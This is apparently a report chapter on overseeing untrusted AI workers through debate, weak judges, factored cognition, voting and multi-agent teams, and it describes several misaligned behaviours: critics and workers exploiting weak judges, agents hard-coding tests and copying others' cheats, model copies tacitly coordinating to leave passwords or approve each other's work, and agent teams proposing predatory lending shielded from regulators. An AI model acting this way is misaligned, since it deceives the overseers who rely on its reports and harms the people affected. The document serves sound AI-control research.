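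Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and the other reviews it and says that a certain function gives the wrong result. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying the library doesn't behave that way. The writer quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. Now the judge only has to look up a version number, which the company's planner could do without understanding the rest of the change. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of a debate's transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that in theory very few are enough, even for complex tasks.

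This depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw. A dishonest debater can try to prevent that by splitting its argument into so many difficult pieces that nobody can tell which one is false. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose on its own in early debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of those ten claims is false but can't tell which. If it picks a range at random, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more, and the honest debater will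 very likely end up disputing a true claim.

Prover-estimator debate changes what the honest side has to do. The prover, Alice, still splits her claim into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, no longer has to find the false one. He only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then choose a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Rounds count down from $k = d$ to $k = 0$, and in each one Alice receives, and Bob loses,

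$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(v_k - \hat p_k).$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is Bob's probability for the claim under discussion, and $a_k$ is 1 if Alice says it is too low, $-1$ if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. The value $v_k$ is 1 if the claim comes out true when the software draws answers to its subclaims from Bob's probabilities, and 0 otherwise. In the last round, the judge's verdict sets $v_k$ instead. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so an honest Alice can make up at the end for anything she lost to a lying Bob in earlier rounds.

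Now suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one to show that he is wrong, but it is probably true, so he is off by only 0.1. If she tries the same thing on the next level, he is off by about 0.01, so she can't profit from a flaw that neither of them can find.

The drawback is that some honest arguments also fail. Alice is sure to be able to win with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that such errors change the conclusion is at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$. Suppose she argues that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$.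 If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, a single error would overturn it, and Bob could defeat her even though she was right.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so she might still win some. It also requires Bob to do somewhat more computing than Alice, and the bound on his work grows steeply with the number of subclaims. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected it.

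Li and colleagues simplified the method and strengthened the guarantee. In their version, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable are not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. The method works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. If the argument has three levels and each claim splits into 99 subclaims, it has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice is lying, one debate reaches a false claim with probability at least $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$, so about 190 debates are enough to catch the lie 95% of the time.

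The company's planner will often need to check less convenient claims. Suppose a worker reports that none of the 400 programs it changed still contains leftover credentials. One bad program makes this false, so $\rho$ is 400, and if there is only one, a random pick has a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. Many safety claims have this form because they say that something happened nowhere. Ordinary software can easily search all 400 programs for credentials, but there may be no such shortcut for harm that takes judgment to recognize. Li and colleagues proved that no debate protocol can do fundamentally better on a given problem if it can only request human judgments and knows nothing about how they are structured.

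### Weak models as judges

Real models meet few of these conditions exactly, so experiments are needed to show whether debate helps them. Recent results are mixed, though the reasons are becoming clearer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a judge who heard only the proposer. Scores are out of 100 and give equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions:

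| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
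| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

The Gemini result is the most encouraging one for a small planner. The judge could solve only one puzzle in eight, but a critic made it much better at judging solutions. Across the three successful pairs, judges improved mostly by rejecting wrong answers they had previously accepted, and accepting wrong answers is the mistake the company most wants to avoid. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so the planner could get most of the benefit from one independent review.

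Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge then checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing from debate, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as statements to summarize. One of those judges was the smallest model in the study. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test its planner for both conditions before relying on it.

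Carro and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about AI judges. In their debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned sides on unfamiliar developments in science and technology. With debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge at about 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

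The two studies may have reached different results because their setups differed. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a solution it thought was right, whereas Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to defend a falsehood. The judge in the first study could also check an objection against the puzzle or program, while the judge in the second had only the debaters' arguments and its own knowledge. If these differences explain the results, the planner can use a critic for a disputed test result but should be wary of using one for a dispute about a strategy paper.

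Workers may also learn what their judge rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the only source of reward. The judge stayed fixed, as a planner would if a company kept it while improving the workers. The stronger model's answers soon got worse while the judge's approval of them rose. Adding a critic largely prevented this. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while the peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate compensated for this.

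The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it learned to write very long critiques, which the judge rated highly, and it soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for good explanations. They could see the problem because they could check the judge's decisions against correct answers in mathematics. A company training workers to write strategy papers would have no such answers and would see only the planner's ratings rise.

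All these experiments set the debaters against each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. If the planner's critic is another copy of the worker, the company has to make sure the critic gains by exposing faults and cannot collude with the worker.

### When the judge hears the answer first

In practice, the planner rarely judges a question without first seeing the worker's answer. The worker reports that the job is done or that it needs more access, and the planner then decides whether to accept the claim. The planner also has information showing that the worker is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied how these conditions affect human judges.

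In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a language model. They got 55% right by themselves and 71% after questioning the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answers. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions where the model was wrong, but not better overall.

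The second experiment gave the judges more favourable conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers saw the model's answer before starting their research and were more confident in it afterwards, even when it was wrong and even when they stood to earn $15 for every correct response. They seem to have taken any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. Half of them also had the model's suggestions for checking its work, but these didn't help. That half got 73% right, and the other half got 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help also averaged 73%.

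These judges were people, so a planner may behave differently, but Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that also found confirmation bias in language models. For example, a worker might ask for permanent access to the company's database and give five reasons. The planner might check three of them, find them accurate and approve the request, even though those three reasons justify only temporary access.

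As a precaution, the planner could write down what it expects a task to need before it reads the worker's request. That may not be enough, since the freelancers also recorded a first opinion before they saw the model's answer. Asking another worker for the best case against the request has somewhat better support, because hearing both sides helped people when the model was wrong. The planner would still have to check that case rather than summarize it, which Elasky and colleagues' smallest judge often failed to do.

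## Does limiting what each worker sees make the whole safer?

A planner that can't always judge its workers' output might instead limit the information they get. It already decides what each worker sees, as the Conductor did with its access lists. It could give a worker one program to update without mentioning the other 399, the company's name or the reason for the change. Having so little information should make it hard for the worker to plan anything against the company.

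Researchers call this approach factored cognition: people or models solve a problem together, with each seeing only a small part of the context. Its first proponents wanted to know how much good work well-meaning people could do under that limit, whereas the company wants to know how much harm the limit would prevent.

### A person who can consult copies of himself

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its best-known form in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). Imagine that Hugh has to answer a question and owns a machine that answers any other question exactly as Hugh would. The Hugh it imitates owns the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If $H(q, M)$ is Hugh's answer to question $q$ with the help of machine $M$, the whole process is

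$$\text{HCH}(q) = H(q, \text{HCH}).$$

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the process. Nobody could run the process forever, but one can cut it off at some depth. If each Hugh may ask five questions and the copies six levels down must answer without help, then 19,531 Hughs work on the problem, and each sees only the question he was given and the answers to at most five of his own. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise model available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though also "a pretty problematic model".

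Pace, in a reference page also titled *Humans Consulting HCH*, links the process to iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that stay aligned as they become more capable. A person first answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, $A_n$, splitting each question into parts and combining the replies. This is the amplification step, and it is slow but should give better answers than the model gives alone. Developers then train a new model to produce the same answers directly, and repeat the cycle:

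$$A_{n+1} = \text{Train}\bigl(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)\bigr).$$

If every round of training copied perfectly, the models would approach HCH. The hope is that a late model would be far more capable than Hugh and still give answers he would endorse, because each answer comes from many small steps he would have taken himself.

All of this assumes that people can divide hard problems into pieces that someone can handle without seeing the rest. Whether they can depends on the problems as well as the people, and researchers can test it without AI.

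### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research group, set out to test it. By July 2018 it had run only informal trials, in which one person broke a question into parts and answered all of them in a web app called Mosaic, according to Ought's *Progress update* (2018). That person remembered the whole question while answering each part, so the trials couldn't show how much harder isolation makes the work. Ought therefore planned trials with about five people who would each see only their own part. By December it had built another app, Relay, which dropped Mosaic's strict tree of questions and answers so that staff could see how people chose to divide the work, according to Ought's second *Progress update* of 2018.

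*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a related experiment in which people took ten-minute turns on mathematical problems. For a problem about prime numbers, one useful subtask was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone could do in a single turn without understanding the rest of the problem. But participants spent other turns tidying earlier notes and working out the next step, and some problems seemed too hard for anyone with only ten minutes.

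In 2019 Ought moved from splitting whole tasks to splitting the evaluation of an expert's work, with more than 60 participants working a combined 150-plus hours a week. In one experiment, staff wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews, some valid and some not. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* reports that participants exposed some of the false claims by finding an implausible step, but disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

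Current language models might do better than those participants, but part of the difficulty comes from missing context and would remain. For example, whether the step "the reviewer calls the plot predictable, so the reviewer disliked the film" holds depends on the rest of the review, and even a more intelligent reader couldn't judge it without seeing the review. The company's planner would have the same problem if it asked 100 workers to check one paragraph each of a strategy paper.

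### Keeping untrusted workers in the dark

Everyone in Christiano's tree is Hugh, who means well. It takes a further argument to show that the same structure would contain workers who may not. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, make a short version of it. If each step has a narrow purpose, they argue, developers can strictly limit what a model sees and what it can affect, and separate agents working on separate steps have less chance to collude. Written out in full, the argument runs:

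1. A worker that sees only a fragment can't tell what the whole job is for.
2. A worker that can't tell what the job is for can't fit its own action into a longer plan.
3. A worker that keeps no memory between tasks can't build up such a plan over time.
4. Serious harm usually takes a plan of many steps, so isolated workers are unlikely to cause it.

Whether a worker can guess the purpose of the job depends on the fragment it sees. A program file usually names the systems it connects to and includes its programmers' comments. A worker that has to replace an old encryption library in a file called "customer_payments" can guess a good deal about the rest of the project, because it has seen thousands of similar projects in training. Models already make similar inferences. They can often detect that someone is testing them, as Casper and colleagues reported, and they do it from details that the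 testers didn't intend as clues. The planner could remove names and comments, but those also help an honest worker do the job properly.

Isolation makes elaborate schemes harder and probably protects most against those that depend on details, since a worker that sees one file can't tell which credentials a later worker will need. It probably protects least against simple habits that all the copies share. For example, it doesn't stop all the workers from keeping their temporary credentials just in case, which can do harm even if no worker has a plan.

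The planner can delete a worker's context after each task, but it can't remove all memory, because the job needs a record that lets others continue it. The participants in the relay left notes, and the company's workers leave shared code, which can carry other messages too. How much a worker can hide in the record depends on the job. A program of 2,000 lines has room for a great deal. In the puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues used, the only record is the position of 20 disks on three pegs, which takes fewer than 32 bits to write down. Only one position is correct after each move, so a worker can't hide anything there without making a mistake that others can see.

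The argument also doesn't cover the model that divides the job, which has to see all of it. In the company, that is the trusted planner. But a small planner that doesn't understand encryption may not know how to split the work, and would naturally ask one of its capable workers for a breakdown. That worker would then know everything and in effect write the instructions for all the others. Meyerson and colleagues tried a similar arrangement to multiply long numbers. Some agents proposed ways of breaking a task into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces. Letting the first agents see the whole problem is harmless in multiplication, but isolation protects the company only to the extent that the trusted model can divide the job itself.

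Some jobs are also hard to divide. Anthropic has separate agents search separate codebases or files for security flaws, which works because the searches are largely independent. Replacing the library in 400 programs can be divided the same way, except where two programs exchange encrypted data and have to change together. Choosing a cloud provider can hardly be divided at all. A worker that sees only the cost figures can't notice that the cheapest option rules out a system the company needs. For such a job, the planner must give at least one worker most of the context, and the result is also among the hardest for the planner to check.

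### A million moves without a mistake

Splitting up a job can work very well when the job divides cleanly. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves. In earlier tests, strong models working alone could handle five or six disks but failed almost every time with more, since one wrong move ruins the solution. In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error.

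Several fresh agents, all instances of the small model GPT-4.1-mini, worked independently on each move. Each agent saw the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted the first answer to get three votes more than any other, and the software passed it to the next agents. The software also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those tended to come from agents whose reasoning had gone wrong.

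Suppose an agent finds the right move with probability $p$, and only one wrong move competes with it. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the right move wins with probability

$$P_{\text{move}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and all $s$ moves are right with probability $P_{\text{move}}^{\,s}$. Let each agent make one mistake in 1,000 moves, which is roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues observed. Without voting, the chance of getting through a million moves is practically zero. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%.

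This works only because the pieces are so small. Two agents will usually agree on a single move, but they will almost never produce the same sequence of 10,000 moves, so there would be almost no matching answers to count. By the same group's cost formula, pieces of 10,000 moves would make the solution more than 10,000 times as expensive at the same error rate.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this treatment unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance, so no agent had to work out how to solve the puzzle, and they left that kind of insight for later research. The current position contains nearly everything an agent needs to know. Each position has a single right move, which makes votes easy to compare, and the puzzle's constraints fit into a few lines, so every one of the million agents could receive them all. The current position also contains nearly everything an agent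 needs in Checkers Jumping, which *LEAD* (2026) uses alongside the Towers of Hanoi to test one-step isolation. In that puzzle, two blocks of $n$ pieces trade places in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.

Even here the errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and before the software filtered out badly formatted answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than expected by chance. Untrusted workers could make this much worse. Voting removes random mistakes but amplifies a preference that most agents share. If each agent picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong one the other 60%, the vote chooses the right move 23% of the time.

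The more useful result for the company may be that a small model was good enough. Meyerson and colleagues argue that small models can do most of the work when it is split into tiny steps, and that using them avoids the risks of more powerful models. If the planner can split part of the maintenance job into steps that small, it could give that part to small trusted models instead of the untrusted workers.

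### Teams against single agents

Little of the company's work looks like a puzzle with a known strategy. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies more realistic jobs and raises a different concern. Its workers were copies of models that behave fairly well alone, but they behaved worse as a team, even though they were not plotting anything.

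In the study, which appeared in April 2026 with support from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shen and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents built on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting jobs, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised companies for harmful conduct. In one, a bank asks how to make its consumer loans more profitable and mentions that its best customers include poor households and some minority communities, who often extend their loans and pay late fees. In the team, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns discussed the request by email, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the same roles, and had to imagine the discussion before writing its proposal.

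The other two tasks were software projects, each with two goals that nobody could fully satisfy at once. The team was organized much like the company. A project manager divided the work among coders, who asked one another to approve their changes. One project was a system for recommending news articles that had to attract many views and avoid misinformation, although Shen and colleagues had given the false articles more views on average. The other was a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

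For the consulting jobs, a panel of seven models from several developers scored each proposal from 1 to 7, separately for business value and ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposal followed principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In the software projects, Shen and colleagues could count views, false articles, costs and missed cases directly.

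With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a shorter account by the same group, reports a large difference on the loan task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to help the bank exploit vulnerable customers and proposed financial education and fairer products. The team proposed aiming loans at postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, offering automatic refinancing to keep people in debt longer, and documenting the strategy so that regulators would find it hard to attack.

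Refusals explain some of the single agents' lead in ethics, because a refusal gets a very high ethics score and single agents refused more often. Over the ten consulting tasks, the lead was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale. When Shen and colleagues compared only the proposals that did what the client asked, the lead was still 2.27 points. About four-fifths of it therefore comes from what the proposals recommended.

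The grading models might also have been reacting to tone, since single agents may use more cautious language. To check this, Shen and colleagues paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one, and asked them to consider only what would happen if a company followed the advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, while the grading models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. The raters therefore also scored the single agents higher, though by a smaller margin. Each proposal had only one rater, and the raters were not specialists in ethics, so the figures are rough.

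### What happened to the constraint

The news project shows most clearly how a constraint can disappear. The instructions to the team called for many views and for misinformation in fewer than 5% of the 50 recommended articles. In one pair of runs, the single agent ranked articles by

$$\text{engagement} \times (1 - 0.7 \times \text{misinformation risk}),$$

which lowers the rank of an article that is likely to be false. The team ranked them by

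$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence},$$

which puts the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 20% of the single agent's recommendations and 88% of the team's, and the team's list drew 4.1 million views against 2.7 million. Meanwhile another agent on the team had written documentation that gave reducing misinformation as one of the system's main goals.

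The team's formula would be a sensible way to decide which articles a human moderator should check first. Its author may have thought that was the purpose, and nothing in the subtask would have corrected the mistake. In another run, a coder had to write the evaluation script without any instructions about misinformation, and devised a method that maximised misinformation. The coder then asked for approval from a colleague, who had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the change without mentioning the conflict.

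Peer review was the team's only safeguard, and it failed often. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) similarly concludes, from daily use of AI agents, that review by a separate instance helps but has systematic limitations. To catch the error in the news project, a reviewer would have had to know that misinformation mattered and check for it. If the subtask leaves the constraint out, a reviewer who reads only the subtask and the code is missing the same information as the worker.

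The consulting teams lost constraints in another way. Some agents considered the whole request and raised ethical objections, while those preparing financial projections or searching the web carried on with their parts. The agents willing to continue often ignored the objectors' emails or stopped writing to them, so fewer objections reached the agent who wrote the final proposal. No agent seems to have set out to bypass the objectors. Other agents, trying to be helpful, added a caution to a harmful suggestion that a single agent would have rejected.

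These experiments don't cleanly test the effect of narrow context, because a team differs from a single agent in many other ways. For instance, a team produces more ideas, so it can find more extreme solutions. The consultants could also write to one another, so they were less isolated than the safety argument requires. A better test would keep the number of workers fixed and vary only what each one sees.

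Shen and colleagues did something similar for communication, building 90 consulting teams that varied in size, structure and rules about who could write to whom. They told some of the agents to ignore ethics. The structure made little difference, but the share of agents with the bad instructions made a clear one. This suggests that the company would gain more from improving its instructions to each worker than from letting the workers talk more. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment told agents to ignore ethics and nobody tried adding the missing constraint.

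### Newer models and other developers

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released three months after Opus 4.1. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the team, they fitted

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 N + \beta_3\, T N,$$

where $T$ is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and $N$ is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is then the difference between a team and a single agent with the older model. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is how much a single agent improved with the newer model, and $\beta_3$ is any further change that only teams saw. The difference between a team and a single agent with the newer model is $\beta_1 + \beta_3$. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics scores came out as follows:

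| Task | Team's difference, Opus 4.1 | Further change for teams | Team's difference, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting (ten tasks) | −0.483 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | No significant change | About the same |

In consulting and sepsis treatment, the difference nearly disappeared, and so did the teams' advantage in business scores. In the news project, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. A team of the newer model did slightly better there than a single agent of the older model, but was still less careful than a single agent of the newer model.

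The reason the news project differed is unclear. Shen and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 had extra alignment training, since Anthropic had tested its safety as an agent, especially in tasks involving email. That would fit the consultants, who worked by email, but the sepsis team used tickets, as the news team did, and its difference closed too. Perhaps the harm has to be apparent from a worker's own subtask. Anyone who writes rules for intensive care can see that patients might die, even if the task is narrow, but a coder who receives a list of scores to sort may have no idea that some belong to false stories. Better training would then help a worker act on a problem it can see, but do much less when the subtask hides the problem. Nobody has tested this explanation, and both models are now more than a year old.

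Even with Opus 4.5, consulting teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores, for example on opening a car plant and on influencing election sentiment. If these rare failures are serious, a company that runs thousands of tasks would have reason to worry even when average scores are close to those of a single agent.

The effect also varied between developers. Sonnet 4, an earlier Claude model, showed large differences like those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent difference. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, which left a team little room to score lower. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so they did worse than single agents at business as well. These results don't show that a team of OpenAI's models would be safe. The harm from dividing work isn't the same for every team, so the company would have to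 measure it for its own workers.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and may gain dangerous abilities that none of them has. Testing one worker therefore doesn't establish that 100 of them are safe when they work on parts of the same job.

### Sending the constraints along

Giving each worker little context keeps a hostile worker from planning, but it also keeps an honest one from noticing harm. A worker that saw the bank's whole request could recognise predatory lending, while one asked only for a list of postcodes by household income would have nothing to object to. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people deliberately got harmful help from well-behaved models by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. A planner that hides the purpose of every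 task can accidentally get harmful help from its own workers in the same way.

The most direct remedy is for the planner to attach the job's constraints to every subtask, as Meyerson and colleagues attached the puzzle's rules to every move. When the company's planner asks a worker to update one program, it would add that the worker must delete any temporary credentials at the end, must not change who can read customer records, and should report anything that might affect customers. It should give the same list to whoever reviews the work and, where it can, have software enforce the rules. These instructions reveal something about the job, such as the existence of customer records, but a worker could often have guessed that much, and honest workers need to know it.

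Some constraints are harder to divide among workers than the work itself. The limit in the news project, fewer than 5% of 50 articles, allows at most two false articles. Suppose ten workers choose five articles each. If the planner allows each worker one false article, the final list could contain ten. If it allows none, the limit holds, but the workers have to give up articles that the rule would have permitted. The planner could instead let them choose freely and count the false articles at the end, provided it can recognise them itself. A limit on how many workers may have database access at once is much easier to enforce, because the software already records permissions and the planner only has to count the workers with access.

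The planner also can't attach a constraint that nobody has thought of. A single agent that sees the whole request may notice an unexpected problem, and workers that each see only a part are less likely to. The company could reduce this loss by adding a reviewer that sees the whole job but has no tools. Even if the reviewer worked out a plan against the company, it could act only through what it wrote to the planner. Workers that can change programs or use credentials would still see only their own parts and the constraints that apply to them.

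## What happens when workers influence or coordinate with one another?

Workers that each see only a small part of a job can still end up acting together, because copies of one model can make the same choice without communicating. Suppose one of the company's workers tries to leave a database password for later workers. It can put the password in whichever file seems the most obvious place. The later workers are copies of the same model, so they will probably look there.

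Workers can also imitate one another. A worker that can't get a program to pass a test might write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. Other workers might then read that code, see that the planner accepted it, and do the same with their own failing tests.

Workers can also agree on a plan. For example, two workers that have to review each other's changes might find this slow and agree, in the review comments, to approve everything without reading it.

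No single defence covers every way workers can influence or coordinate with one another. Banning messages would make agreements harder but wouldn't prevent imitation. If each worker's code were hidden from the others, 100 copies of the same model would still have the same habits.

### The same choice without a message

If two people must pick the same number from 1 to 100 without talking, they do much better than chance, because many choose 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often coordinate this way at least as well as people. They do worse when the obvious choice depends on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than models from different families.

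Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour, and counted how often two people, or two copies of a model, gave the same answer:

| What the instructions rewarded | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differing from the other player | 4% | 27% |

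If a model gives answer $r$ with probability $p_r$, two copies agree with probability $\sum_r p_r^2$. An agreement rate of 72% would result if about 85% of copies gave the same answer and the rest gave scattered answers. If copies agreed on hiding places as often as they do on cities and colours, about 85 of the company's 100 workers would look for the password in the same file.

Habit explains only part of this. The models chose the number 1 for 5.8% of their answers when any positive number would do, but for 78.8% when they had to match the other player. Knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't seem to help them. Ballestero and colleagues found that this information made little difference, and in a cooperative game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) it made coordination worse.

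Copies also have trouble doing different things when they should. Suppose the company has spare processors for about a third of its workers, and each worker decides for itself whether to take one. If $n$ workers decide independently, each with probability $q$, the share $f$ that takes one has variance

$$\text{Var}(f) = \frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

If 100 workers each decide independently whether to take a processor, with probability $q = 1/3$, usually between 24 and 43 of them will take one. If they all decide alike, either all 100 take one or none does, which makes the variance in the number taken 100 times as large.

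Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) came close to producing that extreme in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. Groups of four agents, all running the same model, decided separately whether to take part in something, with a target of one third taking part. Each agent's instructions included an identification number. When all four had the same number, they made the same decision in 91% of groups with GPT-6 Sol and 88% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices would have matched in about 20% of groups. The models had treated the number as a dice roll and joined when it was low. Giving each agent its own random number largely solved the problem.

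*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes the same danger for agents that reason alike about a shared history. They act in unison and overload the resources they share. To the planner, this might look like a coordinated grab for resources, even though no worker tried to take more than its share.

### Copying a cheat

An agent can imitate a colleague without sharing its habits, as long as it can see the colleague's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied imitation in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions before collecting the data. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit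 a correct program that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. Agents cheated by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat, rather than none, raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

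In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. A planner could therefore trigger cheating by explaining how it will grade the work.

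A cheat in the record shows agents a method that works and suggests that the team allows it. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. So approval matters, but most agents copied the cheat even after its approval was reversed.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw one cheated anyway. The company's planner could therefore judge almost every change correctly and still have about a third of its workers copy the changes it rejected.

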